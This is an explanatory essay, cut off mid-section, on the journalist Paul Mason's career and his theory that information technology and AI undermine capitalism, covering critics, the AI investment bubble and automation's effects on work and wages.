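# Paul Mason on automation, postcapitalism and human control of AI

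## Who is Paul Mason, and how did he come to write about technology?

Paul Mason (born 1960) is a British journalist and author who spent fifteen years reporting on business and economics for television. In his best-known book, *PostCapitalism* (2015), he argued that information technology undermines the market economy. Postcapitalism is his name for an economy in which much production and exchange no longer depends on markets and wages. In *Clear Bright Future* (2019) he argued that people must keep intelligent machines under human control, and in 2025 and 2026 he applied both arguments to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Mason trained as a musician, not as an economist or a computer scientist. He came to write about technology through far-left politics, the computer trade press and a decade of reporting on crashes and revolts.

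### From Trotskyism to the trade press

Mason grew up in Leigh, a mining and cotton town in Lancashire, the son of a lorry driver and a primary school headmistress. In a 2016 essay for New Left Review, Rob Lucas quotes Mason's claim to have become "a Marxist at 16, a Trotskyist at 19". Trotskyists advocate workers' revolution and believe the Soviet state under Stalin betrayed it. Mason joined Workers' Power, a small British Trotskyist group, and strikers slept on his floor during the miners' strike of the 1980s. Within months of Gorbachev's fall in 1991, he went to Russia to try to form left-wing trade unions.

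He later gave up Trotskyism, and told the interviewer in Howard (2015), *Paul Mason*, that he had been mistaken. He kept Marx's method, which he called "good enough". In that method, economic conditions create social structures, which shape the ideas people then struggle over. This is why, throughout his writing on technology, he asks what kind of economy and what kind of person a new machine makes possible.

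He turned to journalism around 1991, and by the late-1990s dotcom bubble he was deputy editor of *Computer Weekly*, a trade paper for the IT industry. *Paul Mason*, a profile by the speakers' agency Performing Artistes, credits him with helping to expose a series of IT disasters and with contributing to the paper's work on the role of software in the Chinook helicopter crash on the Mull of Kintyre. In 2001 he joined the BBC's *Newsnight* as business editor, making his first live appearance on 11 September. He became its economics editor in 2008.

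In 2006 Mason became the first person on British television to broadcast from inside Second Life, an online virtual world where users build their own surroundings. He told Howard that the early users mostly built ideal communities, including a German social-democratic village that floated in the air. He expected people to do much the same in reality once economic problems disappeared, with society breaking up into many different experiments. He kept this expectation even though he later saw Second Life turn abusive.

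His first book, *Live Working or Die Fighting* (2007), paired episodes of labour history with present-day workers' struggles. In September 2008 he reported from outside the investment bank Lehman Brothers as it collapsed, and in *Meltdown* (2009) he looked for the causes of the crash. Lucas finds the technological theme emerging in that book, where Mason identified information technology as the force behind neoliberalism, the policy of extending markets and competition across society, and as the sign of a break in capitalism's regular cycles of growth.

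### The graduate without a future

According to International Socialism, Mason posted the list "Twenty reasons why it's kicking off everywhere" on his BBC blog on 5 February 2011, less than a week before the Egyptian president Hosni Mubarak fell. It went viral, and he expanded it into the book *Why It's Kicking Off Everywhere*, about the revolts of 2010 and 2011, from Tunisia and Egypt to the Occupy camps in Western cities. His speaking notes for a lecture at the London School of Economics, Mason (2012), *Why it's Kicking Off Everywhere*, lay out the argument in order.

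Mason argued that young people had expected credit, rising house prices and a pension if they studied and worked hard, with a welfare state behind them. After 2008 a whole generation realised that they would get none of it. This produced a new social type, "the graduate without a future". Mason borrowed an idea from Hippolyte Taine, the nineteenth-century historian of the French Revolution, that anyone who fears revolution should worry less about the poor than about poor lawyers. Taine's lawyers starved in garrets, and Mason added that "now in every freezing garret there is a laptop."

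The laptop matters because it makes organising easier. Before cheap networks, a protest movement needed a party or a union to reach people and hold them together, and that required leaders, discipline and long commitment. Networks let individuals assemble with limited commitment, protest against one target and disperse. Mason's example is Egypt. Wael Ghonim, an Egyptian working in Dubai, set up a Facebook page for Khaled Said, a young man murdered in Alexandria, and tens of thousands of young Egyptians gathered around it. By the time they reached the streets in January 2011, they had agreed on key decisions online, and the state could no longer use television to control what they knew.

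Mason did not think Facebook caused the revolutions. He said that would be like crediting the English Civil War to the printing press, when the Levellers would have said they were doing it because of God. In an interview with McKeown, *2011 how protest changed the debate*, he said that the graduate with no future had "proved" more decisive than organised labour at that point.

He then made a larger claim about character. The sociologist Manuel Castells had studied internet users in Catalonia and reported that people with a project of personal or political autonomy used the internet more, and that the more they used it, the more autonomous they became from society's rules and institutions. Castells proposed the term "networked individual", which Mason adopted. In Mason's later work, it means the educated, connected person he expects to replace the industrial worker as the agent of change.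 Much of his theory depends on this figure, but the lecture offers little evidence for it. Mason conceded that the early researchers had studied tiny groups of hackers, geeks and gamers. He argued that because Facebook was approaching a billion users, the same changes must be spreading in a weaker form through millions of people, but he cited no measurement of this.

He was more open about the political weakness. In the caveats to his original blog post, he wondered what would happen to the new spirit when it met an old-style dictatorship with about 300 Abrams tanks. Shin (2011), *Paul Mason*, excerpted the post for his publisher, Verso. An answer came in July 2013, when Egypt's army removed the elected president and took power. Networks had been much better at bringing people into a square than at deciding who governed afterwards.

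The last part of the lecture anticipates *PostCapitalism*. Mason opened with 1345, when Edward III of England was about to default on his Italian bankers. English feudalism survived, but the merchants and craftsmen, who hardly figured in anyone's picture of the feudal order, were the beginnings of what replaced it. Mason asked whether the crisis of 2008 was a "50 year moment", the end of one long wave of capitalist growth and the start of another, or a "500 year moment" like the end of feudalism. He thought the second conceivable because he had concluded from the economist Paul Romer's work that information products lose their price unless monopolies hold it up. In January 2012 he provisionally decided that this was "only" a 50-year turn, because there was too much pent-up energy in the market system, but three years later he had changed his mind.

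### From Corbyn to Starmer, and to defence

Mason moved to Channel 4 News in 2013 as culture and digital editor and became its economics editor the next year. In February 2016 he announced that he was leaving to work "outside the impartiality framework front-line public service TV reporting demands". According to the *Biography* on his website, he left to campaign against Brexit and get involved in Labour politics.

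Jeremy Corbyn, from the party's left, was then Labour leader. Within weeks the Conservative chancellor, George Osborne, told Parliament that Labour was taking advice from "the revolutionary Marxist broadcaster Paul Mason". In a reply printed by Steerpike, the *Spectator*'s gossip column, Mason called himself a "radical social democrat" who wanted a sector of co-operatives and open-source projects to grow alongside the market and the state, as part of a long transition. His old comrades accepted this description. Reviewing *PostCapitalism* for Workers' Power in *Paul Mason's fully automated reformism*, Yorke observed that the next stage of society in the book is not socialism.

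Mason defended Corbyn through the leadership challenge of 2016. By May 2022 he called himself a supporter of Corbyn's successor, Keir Starmer, who took the party back towards the centre, and was criticising Corbyn's record on antisemitism, defence and Brexit. Between 2022 and 2024 he sought selection as a Labour candidate in four constituencies, the last of which was Corbyn's own, but never reached a shortlist. Writers to his left saw his shift as a surrender. Wright, in *There are contradictions in Paul Mason's view of Starmerism*, accused the "once-radical commentator" of passing off Starmer's timidity as left-wing.

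Much of his work is now on defence. He co-authored Labour's Defence Industrial Strategy as the party prepared for government in 2024, and that May he became a fellow of the Council on Geostrategy, a London think tank. In 2026 the University of Exeter gave him an honorary post in the same field. His website dates this shift to 2018, though Lucas had already remarked in 2016 that Mason backed Occupy and Corbyn while seeming to call for an upgrade of British nuclear weapons. The website still describes him as a radical social democrat.

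### How much did Labour take from him?

Reviewers and academics have credited Mason with much more influence over Corbyn's Labour than the documentary record supports, at least on technology. A 2019 review of *Clear Bright Future* in Prospect called him the Corbyn left's "leading thinker". Pitts and Dinerstein (2017), in *Corbynism's conveyor belt of ideas*, argued that Mason's *Postcapitalism* and *Inventing the Future*, by Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, had carried postcapitalist ideas into the mainstream of the party.

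John McDonnell, Corbyn's shadow chancellor, made his first big statement on technology in a November 2015 speech at Imperial College London, which promised "socialism with an iPad". Cant (2015), in *'Socialism with an iPad'*, saw the influence of Srnicek and Williams in the speech and did not mention Mason. That same week Eaton (2015), in *How John McDonnell is trying to reframe the economic debate*, recalled a complaint from some on the left that Corbyn had failed to address the trends described in Mason's *PostCapitalism*. People around the party were evidently reading the book, but they cited it as something the leadership had neglected.

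McDonnell then organised a series of public talks, the New Economics tour. LabourList's *John McDonnell launches 'New Economics' public debate tour* (2016) gives the original programme, which assigned the seminar on technology and the future of work to Francesca Bria, Srnicek and Daniel Susskind. Mason joined later, and LabourList's *Labour signs up Varoufakis and Paul Mason to New Economics roadshow* (2016) quotes McDonnell welcoming him as "a serious thinker". His lecture was about economic policy in a global slowdown, and IBTimes UK's *Tories mock Labour over links with former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis* places it in Manchester on 20 April 2016. The economist Simon Wren-Lewis, one of McDonnell's official advisers, broadly agreed with the lecture on his blog Mainly Macro (2016). He picked out Labour's fiscal rule, a 4% inflation target and the use of newly created money to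 pay for public spending, none of which concerned automation or information goods.

Mason's ideas overlap somewhat with McDonnell's. McDonnell (2016), in *John McDonnell on Labour's Economic Policy*, told an audience at the London School of Economics that new technology was creating chances to decentralise power, and that Labour should look to co-operatives and other forms of ownership beyond the private firm and the nationalised industry. He even borrowed from the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek the point that central bureaucracies cannot process all the information in a complex society. All of these themes also appear in *PostCapitalism*, but McDonnell credited older sources, including the political theorist Harold Laski and the co-operative movement from the Rochdale Pioneers onwards. Mason was not among the eight economic advisers McDonnell listed in the speech, and in March 2016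 he denied that he was formally advising the party.

Corbyn's Digital Democracy Manifesto of summer 2016, which supported co-operatively owned online platforms, sounds even closer to Mason, but Barbrook coordinated the writing, according to P2P Foundation's *Richard Barbrook on the Corbyn Campaign's Digital Democracy Manifesto*. Despite their talk of a conveyor belt, Pitts and Dinerstein conceded that Labour's 2017 election manifesto was "short on such thinking" and offered wage rises and nationalisation instead. Mason may well have helped make such ideas respectable on the British left, but he does not appear as an author of Labour's technology policy.

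### The works discussed later

- *PostCapitalism* (2015) sets out the theory that an economy built on information cannot remain a capitalist one.
- *Clear Bright Future* (2019) defends human freedom and agency against markets and intelligent machines.
- *How to Stop Fascism* (2021) covers the history and ideology of fascism and how to resist it.
- Mason's column *Artificial intelligence and the end of capitalism* (2025) restates the theory ten years on, with a warning that the owners of digital technology will gain unmatched power long before any machine out-thinks people.
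- Mason's column *Will AI destroy capitalism* (from the same recent run of columns) takes up AI agents, systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions.
- *Postcapitalism and Agentic AI* (2026) is a paper that brings the 2015 theory to bear on such agents.

### Four economic terms

Mason's argument depends on four ideas from economics, three of them standard and the fourth disputed.

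**Marginal cost** is the cost of producing one more unit of something. A bakery that has already paid for its oven and rent still needs flour, power and some of the baker's time for each extra loaf, so the marginal cost of a loaf might be 60 pence. A novelist may spend two years on a book, but once the file exists, the marginal cost of another e-book copy is close to zero.

A **non-rival good** is one that a person can use without leaving less of it for others. A soup recipe is non-rival because a thousand cooks can follow it at once, whereas a bowl of soup is rival because if one guest eats it, another cannot. Whether a good is non-rival doesn't depend on whether people can be kept from using it. Only subscribers can watch a streaming service's films, but the films are still non-rival because one more viewer takes nothing away from the rest.

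**Economic rent** is income from controlling something scarce, above what was needed to get it produced. Suppose the only car park beside a stadium costs its owner £5 a space to run, including a return good enough to keep her in the business, and she charges £30 on match days. The other £25 is rent. She can charge it because nobody else can build a car park there. If a rival opened next door, competition would soon bring the price down. Patents and copyrights can have the same effect for an idea, because the law keeps competitors out.

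The **labour theory of value**, which Marx developed from earlier economists, holds that a commodity's value depends on the "socially necessary" labour time, meaning the time a typical worker needs to produce it with typical tools. If a table normally takes ten hours, including the work that went into the timber and the wear on the saw, a slow joiner who takes twenty does not make a more valuable table. If a new machine then cuts the normal time to two hours, the value of every such table falls, including those still made by hand. Marx also used the theory to explain profit. A joiner might work eight hours for a wage that buys goods that took only five hours of labour to make, and the employer keeps the product of the other three. After the 1870s, most economists abandoned this account for marginalism, which explains prices by what buyers will pay for one more unit and what it costs sellers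 to supply it. Mason kept the older theory because it clearly implies that a good's value falls towards zero when reproducing it takes no further labour.

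## Why does Mason think information technology undermines capitalism?

In *PostCapitalism*, Mason combined the labour theory of value with a theory of economic history. He argued that capitalism has survived its crises by reorganising around new technologies roughly every fifty years. The latest reorganisation should have begun around 1990 but stalled, partly because employers found it easier to hold down wages and partly because the new technology produces goods that markets cannot price in the usual way.

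### Waves of about fifty years

The Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratieff thought that capitalist economies went through upswings and downswings of about twenty-five years each, driven by the periodic need to renew infrastructure. Mason accepts these waves but explains them differently. As Lucas summarises the book in New Left Review, a wave begins when money that has built up in the financial system moves into new technologies. Growth is fast, profits rise and employers can afford to share some of the gains. Eventually over-investment or inflation ends the boom, and employers try to protect their profits by cutting wages and replacing skilled workers with cheaper ones.

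Mason argues that what happens next depends on whether workers resist. If they give in, employers can keep using the old methods at lower wages. If they resist, employers can't do this, so capital moves into finance and then into the next set of technologies, usually with the state organising the change. Mason thus gives strikes and unions a role that most theories of innovation give to inventors and entrepreneurs.

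| Wave | Leading technologies | Workers' resistance in the downswing, on Mason's account |
|---|---|---|
| 1790–1848 | Factories, steam power, canals | Chartism and the 1842 General Strike forced the state to reform, and factory laws stopped employers from replacing skilled men with women and children |
| 1848–mid-1890s | Railways, telegraph, steamships | The first mass labour movements resisted automation, and capital turned to monopolies, tariffs and empire |
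| 1890s–1945 | Electricity, telephone, steel | Wages could not fall fast enough, which led to the end of the gold standard and to state spending on growth |
| Late 1940s–2008 | Transistors, synthetic materials, factory automation | Resistance collapsed in the 1980s |

The last row breaks the pattern. Neoliberal governments used mass unemployment to weaken organised labour, which they had decided could not coexist with a modern economy. Employers could then get by on low wages and low-value production. After 1989 new markets opened and the global supply of labour doubled, which kept the old wave going until 2008. The fifth wave, which should have grown out of computer networks, mobile phones and information goods, never fully developed.

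### Are the waves real?

Long waves may be an artefact of smoothing. To find a slow cycle in figures that vary widely from year to year, researchers usually smooth them, for instance by replacing each year's figure with the average of the nine years centred on it. Neighbouring averages share eight of their nine figures, so even random numbers seem to rise and fall gradually. Mason cited Andrey Korotayev and Sergey Tsirel, who found the waves in unsmoothed GDP figures, and Tyfield (2016), in *On Paul Mason's 'Post-Capitalism'*, accepts their result. Their finding addresses the smoothing problem, but capitalism has had time for only four full waves since 1790, which are few cases from which to conclude that a fifth was due.

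In *Henryk Grossmann 2.0*, the media scholar Fuchs objected to the fixed length of Mason's waves. Mason calls fifty-year cycles the long-term rhythm of the profit system, yet his fourth wave lasts sixty years. He can attribute the extra decade to the defeat of the unions. But if politics can lengthen a wave by a decade, a delay in the fifth wave is weak evidence that the cycle has ended.

Fuchs also complained that Mason ignored the Marxist economist Ernest Mandel, who had combined Kondratieff's waves with Marx's theory of profit in the 1970s. The omission matters because Mandel held that an upswing needs a rising rate of profit. If so, crushing the unions and holding down wages could have helped to launch a fifth wave, whereas Mason thinks they prevented one.

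Tyfield drew on economic historians who found that steam and electricity contributed most to growth in the wave after the one usually associated with them. If computers followed the same pattern, disappointing growth from them in 2015 would be normal. He expected capitalism to renew itself around information.

The economist Ann Pettifor rejected Kondratieff waves altogether. In openDemocracy's *Is capitalism 'mutating' into an infotech utopia?*, she objected to Mason describing the post-war boom as a "Kondratieff upswing on steroids". She argued that John Maynard Keynes, Harry Dexter White and their colleagues designed the boom at the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, and that governments could bring finance under control again. Mason's own chapter on the period partly supports her, since he credits the boom to stable currencies and strict limits on banks.

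Mason had already considered a programme like hers in his lecture *Keynes and our grandchildren* (2014), where he sketched a new global currency system, limits on financial profit and a shift of income towards labour. He thought these measures might produce another upswing were it not for a problem Keynes never faced, the abundance of information goods. His case against capitalism therefore depends much more on those goods than on the waves.

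### Goods that cost almost nothing to copy

Competition normally pushes the price of a good towards its marginal cost. An extra copy of a song costs almost nothing to make, so a price that low would pay nobody for writing it. Mason, following Romer, therefore thought that only a monopoly could hold up the price of information. His favourite example was Apple's iTunes store, which could charge 99p for a track indefinitely, and he took this as a sign that market forces were hardly at work. In *Postcapitalism*, a review of Mason's book, Parker quotes his blunter version: "Apple's mission statement, properly expressed, is to prevent the abundance of music".

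Kenneth Arrow had pointed out the drawback of such monopolies in the 1960s. Property rights reward inventors, but to the extent that these rights succeed, people use the invention less than they could. Mason concluded from this that an economy which made full use of information could not have a free market or absolute intellectual property rights. The logic is sound, but it does not show that any economy will ever make full use of its information. Horton, reviewing the book for a London School of Economics blog, observed that capitalism has always created scarcity amid plenty. Thomas Carlyle was already complaining in the nineteenth century that there was a glut of shirts while many people had none to wear.

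Mason applied the argument to physical objects as well as songs and software. An aircraft engineer told him that his team had run 12 stress tests on the tail fin of the Tornado jet in the 1970s, and 186 million computer stress tests on the tail fin of its replacement, the Typhoon. Mason argued that as more of the work of making a physical object turns into information, its cost should fall too.

In the past, cheaper goods freed people to want new things, and industries grew up to supply them. Mason doubted this would happen again, because he thought services could be automated too. Following the French writer André Gorz, he expected capitalism to end up selling affection and company, in a small economy of declining value.

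Mason also had to explain what would grow in place of the shrinking market, and he drew on the legal scholar Yochai Benkler's account of peer production. Benkler and the French economist Yann Moulier Boutang regard peer production as part of a new kind of capitalism. Mason, who compared it to the conquest of the Americas "but without the gold", disagreed because free goods can be extremely useful and still bring in very little revenue.

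Mason's idea of who would build the new economy came partly from the management writer Peter Drucker, who had predicted a "universal educated person", a kind of manager-intellectual. Mason broadened this into the networked individual. Parker found the account inconsistent because the book says in one place that these people have little interest in politics and in another that they are hungry for radical change. The evidence that peer production is growing is also thin. Lucas suspected that the hours people volunteer to open-source software are tiny compared with the paid hours spent on commercial code.

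Jeremy Rifkin made a similar forecast in *The Zero Marginal Cost Society*. He expected the merging of communications, energy and transport networks to push marginal costs to near zero and create a "Collaborative Age" by mid-century. Fuchs accuses both writers of expecting technology to abolish capitalism by itself. That is not quite fair to Mason, who expects monopolies to obstruct the change and wants governments to break them up. Mason also draws on Marx to explain why prices should fall.

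### The machine that never wears out

In an 1858 notebook passage that scholars call the "Fragment on Machines", Marx imagined an economy in which knowledge had become the driving force of production. He called this shared knowledge, once embodied in machines, the "general intellect". When output depends on it more than on hours worked, labour time stops being a sensible measure of wealth. Marx thought this contradiction could destroy the foundations of capitalism.

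Under the labour theory of value, the labour used to make a machine is passed on gradually to its products. If a machine takes 1,000 hours to make and turns out 10,000 products before it wears out, each product receives 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1 hours. If it lasts for a million products, each receives 0.001 hours. In Mason's words, "a machine that lasts for ever, or can be made with no labour" adds no labour hours to its products. He saw software as close to such a machine, because it does not wear out and a copy takes almost no labour.

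The products do not become free. If each one also takes half an hour of direct work, its value, leaving materials aside, falls only from 0.6 hours of labour to 0.5. Mason's argument therefore depends on the effect spreading. Free software makes machines cheaper, which makes materials and consumer goods cheaper, and cheaper consumer goods reduce the cost of labour. His book includes a rudimentary model of this process.

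Fuchs argues that Mason misread Marx. When Marx wrote that labour time must cease to be the measure of wealth, he was describing a society after capitalism, in which workers had already taken control of their own surplus labour. Roman Rosdolsky, who wrote a well-known study of the notebooks, read the passage the same way. If they are right, Mason can't cite Marx for support, but his argument about the free machine doesn't depend on what Marx meant. Mason also admits that Marx had dropped the idea by the time he wrote *Capital*.

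Fuchs's figures are weaker evidence against the theory than he thinks. Annual hours worked in German IT and information services rose 40%, from 765 million in 2000 to 1.069 billion in 2010, because software needs new versions, updates and support. The industry still needs plenty of labour, but the labour in each copy can fall while the total rises, if the number of copies grows faster than the hours worked. Fuchs also cites 2015 profits of $44.5 billion at Apple, $20.7 billion at Microsoft and $13.7 billion at Google. He attributes them to the exploitation of labour, from Foxconn's assembly lines in China to the unpaid time of internet users. Mason would call much of the money monopoly rent, and the totals alone don't show who is right.

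Lucas raised the more serious problem that cheaper inputs can revive profits. For example, a firm that spends 80 on machines and materials and 20 on wages, and makes a surplus of 20, has a rate of profit of 20 ÷ 100, or 20%. If free software halves the cost of the machines and materials, the firm makes the same surplus on an outlay of 60, and the rate rises to 33%. Mason's mechanism could therefore prolong capitalism. Mason believed that the market would still lose whole areas of activity, but he did not show that this loss must outweigh the gain from cheaper inputs.

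Lucas also doubted that the decline has an end point. The shares in the example fall from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001 but never reach zero, and an economy could similarly become less and less capitalist without ceasing to be capitalist. The process would finish only if everything from growing food to mending roads needed no labour.

### Monopoly, and what would prove him wrong

In *The new spirit of postcapitalism*, Mason described how companies try to stop their prices from falling to nothing. They buy up rivals, lock customers into products that work only with each other, charge rents for the use of platforms and make sure they know far more about their customers than the customers know about them. Textbook economics treats monopoly and rent-seeking as temporary, but Mason concluded that the private sector now needs them permanently.

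Pettifor thought Mason underestimated how well this defence works. She cited paywalls and Uber against his account of free information and sharing. Her account of Uber is awkward for his theory because free and open-source software makes it easier for the company to collect rent, by taking a cut from drivers who supply their own cars, sometimes bought with loans at about 21% interest.

Ten years after the book, Mason (2025), in *The artificial intelligence bubble, the debt crisis and the threat of war*, replied that he had foreseen two possible outcomes. Information technology would produce either an "ultra-monopolised" capitalism that severely weakened other businesses or, where people could defeat the monopolies, islands of non-profit production based on sharing. The book does contain both possibilities, but Mason also states in it that an economy based on information "cannot be a capitalist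 economy", which is wrong if monopoly capitalism can last.

Mason's theory is hard to refute because it allows for both monopoly and its opposite. It would still be wrong if many competing firms made good profits from information goods over several decades, reinvested them and paid rising wages, while peer production remained marginal. This is roughly the fifth wave that Tyfield expects. Long and widely shared prosperity under the monopolies would also count against Mason, because he says that they sap the rest of the economy and that the system is unsustainable in the long term. He often cites the growth of monopoly, but that alone does not distinguish his theory from Pettifor's.

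### AI companies and the bubble

Mason (2026) took large language models as a new case in *Will AI kill capitalism?*, written days after Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, floated on the stock market. He called Anthropic's business model "an attempt to monopolise all information produced in human history", along with all data on human behaviour.

This is an exaggeration. Information is non-rival, so training a model on a book doesn't stop anyone else from using the book. An AI company can keep only its trained model, computers and customers to itself, and it still has competitors. In *Can we escape AI slavery?*, the economist Varoufakis (2026) argues that a start-up such as China's DeepSeek can wipe out a rival's profits overnight.

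Mason proposes to erode the property rights of information owners by rewarding the creators and then treating what they made as a public good. A change in the law could do this for a song or a patented drug. But AI companies protect their most valuable models largely by keeping the files on their own servers, so a government would have to force the companies to publish them. Weaker copyright might even help these companies, since they train their models on other people's work.

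AI also fits the zero-marginal-cost argument less well than music does. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, but every answer it produces takes electricity and time on expensive chips, and a chip handling one customer's request has less capacity for others. Unlike the model, the chips also wear out, and Mason notes how quickly they become obsolete.

Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from 48 cents in the second, according to figures from Sacra, an investment research firm. This spending covers more than serving customers, so it overstates the cost of each use. But Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to $5 billion of higher-cost short-term computing. Extra capacity was becoming more expensive for the company, whereas another copy of a song costs almost nothing regardless of demand.

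Mason's forecast of a crash is separate from his theory that information technology undermines capitalism, which he says never depended on machines matching human intelligence. In October 2025 he described money going round in a circle, as the chip-maker Nvidia invested its profits in OpenAI and other companies that bought chips or computing. He argued that if progress stalled or the money ran out, language-model developers would go bankrupt, the big cloud companies would lose revenue and the stock market would crash. A month later he wrote that the bubble would "inevitably" burst, but he gave no date.

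The bubble had not burst by late November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the flotation raised a record $81.3 billion, slightly less than Mason's figure of $85 billion. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, gave an opening price of $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. The shares closed at about $97, and Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, put the company's value at $1.3 trillion. The two valuations must be based on different share counts, because the price fell only 13% between the open and the close. The wider market was weaker, and Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, noted that US indexes had hit seven-month lows.

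Commentators disagree about whether Anthropic makes money. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, called it "nowhere near profitable", while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called it profitable, citing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Sacra's breakdown explains much of the confusion. Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of that came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, and its operating loss was only $1.26 billion. Anthropic is not close to the bankruptcy in Mason's scenario.

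Mowshowitz puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Sacra's customer figures imply revenue of about $35 billion over the twelve months to September, so the commitments equal more than twenty years of sales at that level. If revenue does not keep growing fast enough to cover them, Mason's chain of failures becomes much more plausible.

Even a crash would not show that capitalism was giving way to something else. Varoufakis expects the big technology companies to keep collecting rents after any bust. The dotcom crash of 2000 ruined many internet firms, but fifteen years later Google was among the forty largest companies in the world.

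## What does Mason expect automation and AI to do to work, and what would he do about it?

Mason wants machines to do as much of the work as possible. He thinks employers have been slow to automate because low-paid workers are often cheaper than machines. His programme would make labour more expensive and give everyone an income that does not depend on a job. In 2026 he built a simulation of the political struggle he expects AI to cause in Britain.

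### The 47 per cent figure

For the scale of automation, Mason relied on *The Future of Employment*, a 2013 paper by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. They asked machine-learning specialists to read descriptions of 70 American occupations and decide whether computers could do the work. They used these answers to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases. The classifier used nine measures of things computers did badly, such as manual dexterity, originality and negotiation, to give each of 702 occupations a probability of automation. Occupations with a probability above 70% employed 47% of American workers.

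The percentage reflects what specialists in 2013 thought machines would be technically able to do, perhaps within a decade or two. It doesn't forecast unemployment, because employers also consider wages and the price of machines, and new jobs may appear. In 2019 Mason wrote of a potential for "the decisive automation of physical work", which he put at "47 per cent of jobs or 43 per cent of tasks". But Frey and Osborne's high-risk group also included a lot of office and sales work. Jobs and tasks aren't interchangeable either, since a nurse who hands 43% of her tasks to a machine may still have a job.

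Later estimates were mostly much lower. In 2016 economists writing for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, used surveys of what individual workers actually did and put only 9% of jobs at high risk. A bookkeeper who spends half the week with clients, for example, is harder to replace than the standard description of bookkeeping suggests. In *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), Britain's fiscal watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), says AI could substitute for about 10% of the British labour force over ten years and complement the work of another 30%.

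Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, describe the labour-market effects so far in American macroeconomic data as "relatively muted", with mixed evidence on starting wages in the occupations most exposed to AI. They point out that this evidence is consistent both with effects that stay modest and with the first stage of extreme ones.

### Jobs that need not exist

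Mason attributed the slow pace of automation to its expected effects on society. In the 2015 extract from his book, reposted by ZNetwork as *The end of capitalism has begun*, he described the coming wave of automation as "currently stalled because our social infrastructure cannot bear the consequences". In February 2016 he wrote in the Guardian that fear of mass unemployment was holding the technology back. Wringham (2016), in *Automation Revolution*, quotes his description of the result, "millions of low skilled jobs that do not need to exist".

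His standard example is the car wash, which used to be a machine and is now what *Our economic problem isn’t robots, it’s low-wage car-washes* calls "five guys with rags". He counted 20,000 hand car washes in Britain. Figures from the economics commentator Duncan Weldon, relayed in Marginal Revolution's *People are Taking the Robots’ Jobs* (2022), confirm the trend, with the number of automatic roller washes halving between 2003 and 2018 while the number of hand washes rose by half. British manufacturers also had barely 100 robots per 10,000 workers in 2020, fewer than manufacturers in Slovenia or Slovakia.

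Mason argues that information machines replace people faster than they create skilled jobs, which pushes the displaced into low-paid work. The car wash example fits the second part of this account much better than the first, because there people replaced the machine. At a Cambridge seminar, recorded in *Paul Mason's Postcapitalism talk and discussion* (2015), he asked how eight men could undercut the machine, and noted that such workers often have no legal right to be in the country. That explanation rests on weak bargaining power, and would hold even if nobody had invented the microchip. He concluded that society should promote automation, "but we have to do it socially."

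Mason also borrows the anthropologist David Graeber's phrase "bullshit jobs", though Graeber meant jobs that the people doing them think are pointless, many of them well-paid office jobs. Car-wash workers provide a service that customers want, but Mason objects that a machine could provide it.

Platform companies make cheap labour easier to use. Uber's app offers drivers their trips, sets the fares and can cut off people with poor ratings, so the company can direct a large workforce with few human managers. Mason argues that such firms attract billions in offshore capital with no productive use elsewhere, and strangle competitors such as local taxi trades. In *Entrevista a Paul Mason* (Bellver, 2018), he said that Uber and Airbnb would practically disappear if regulators defended citizens. This claim has since had a partial test in Britain, where Uber carried on operating after the Supreme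 Court ruled in 2021 that its drivers were workers with a right to the minimum wage and paid holiday. The court reached that decision largely because the company controlled drivers so closely through the app.

### Will wages collapse?

By late 2025 Mason was more concerned with what would happen to pay than with how many jobs machines could do, and he sorted economists into three schools. Some expect AI to create new tasks, as earlier technologies did. Cinema put vaudeville stagehands out of work but created jobs for usherettes and production assistants, and a van driver might end up monitoring a fleet of delivery drones. Others think AI will automate most work with things, and even innovation, but that this work will then shrink as a share of the economy while care, dentistry and hypnotherapy grow. The most pessimistic think AI will end the two-hundred-year pattern in which innovation created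 as many jobs as it destroyed.

Mason's example of the pessimistic view is a paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task a human can. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines become able to do increasingly complex ones. If there is a limit to the complexity people can handle, machines eventually reach it. Employers then have no reason to pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work, and wages collapse. Mason left out another case in the paper, in which there are always enough harder tasks left for people and wages may rise forever. He also expected wages to lag behind productivity long before any collapse, which would cause a slump in consumption.

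So far, the British record favours the optimists. According to the OBR, labour's share of national income has stayed at around 55% since the mid-1980s, through the arrival of personal computers and the internet. This counts against Mason's 2015 claim that information technology had already loosened the link between work and wages. AI could still break the pattern, but only if it affects workers differently from earlier computers.

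### A basic income and a "wiki-state"

*Capitalism is finished*, by Pawłowski, reports that Mason would rather reduce the amount of work than create more of it for low-paid people. The programme in *PostCapitalism*, which Lucas summarises in New Left Review, starts with a universal basic income of £6,000 a year and a rise in the minimum wage to £18,000. These would allow a shorter working week and let people turn down bad jobs. If nobody will wash cars for very low pay, the owner of a car wash has to buy a machine, so Mason's basic income is partly a way to speed up automation. It would still have a purpose if robots took very few jobs, which gives him an answer to criticism such as Left Futures' *No, robots are not going to take all the jobs* (2017). That article targeted his version of the automation argument because he put it so coherently.

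The sums are less generous than they look. Britain had about 51 million adults in 2015, so paying each of them £6,000 would have cost about £306 billion a year, or 16% of GDP, before any savings on other benefits. Each person would have received only £115 a week, and few people could refuse work on that alone. Mason's proposed minimum wage comes to about £9.23 an hour for a 37.5-hour week, compared with a legal minimum of £6.70 at the time. By 2026, governments with no intention of ending capitalism had raised the legal minimum to £12.71, which is close to Mason's figure adjusted for inflation.

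The rest of the programme concerns ownership:

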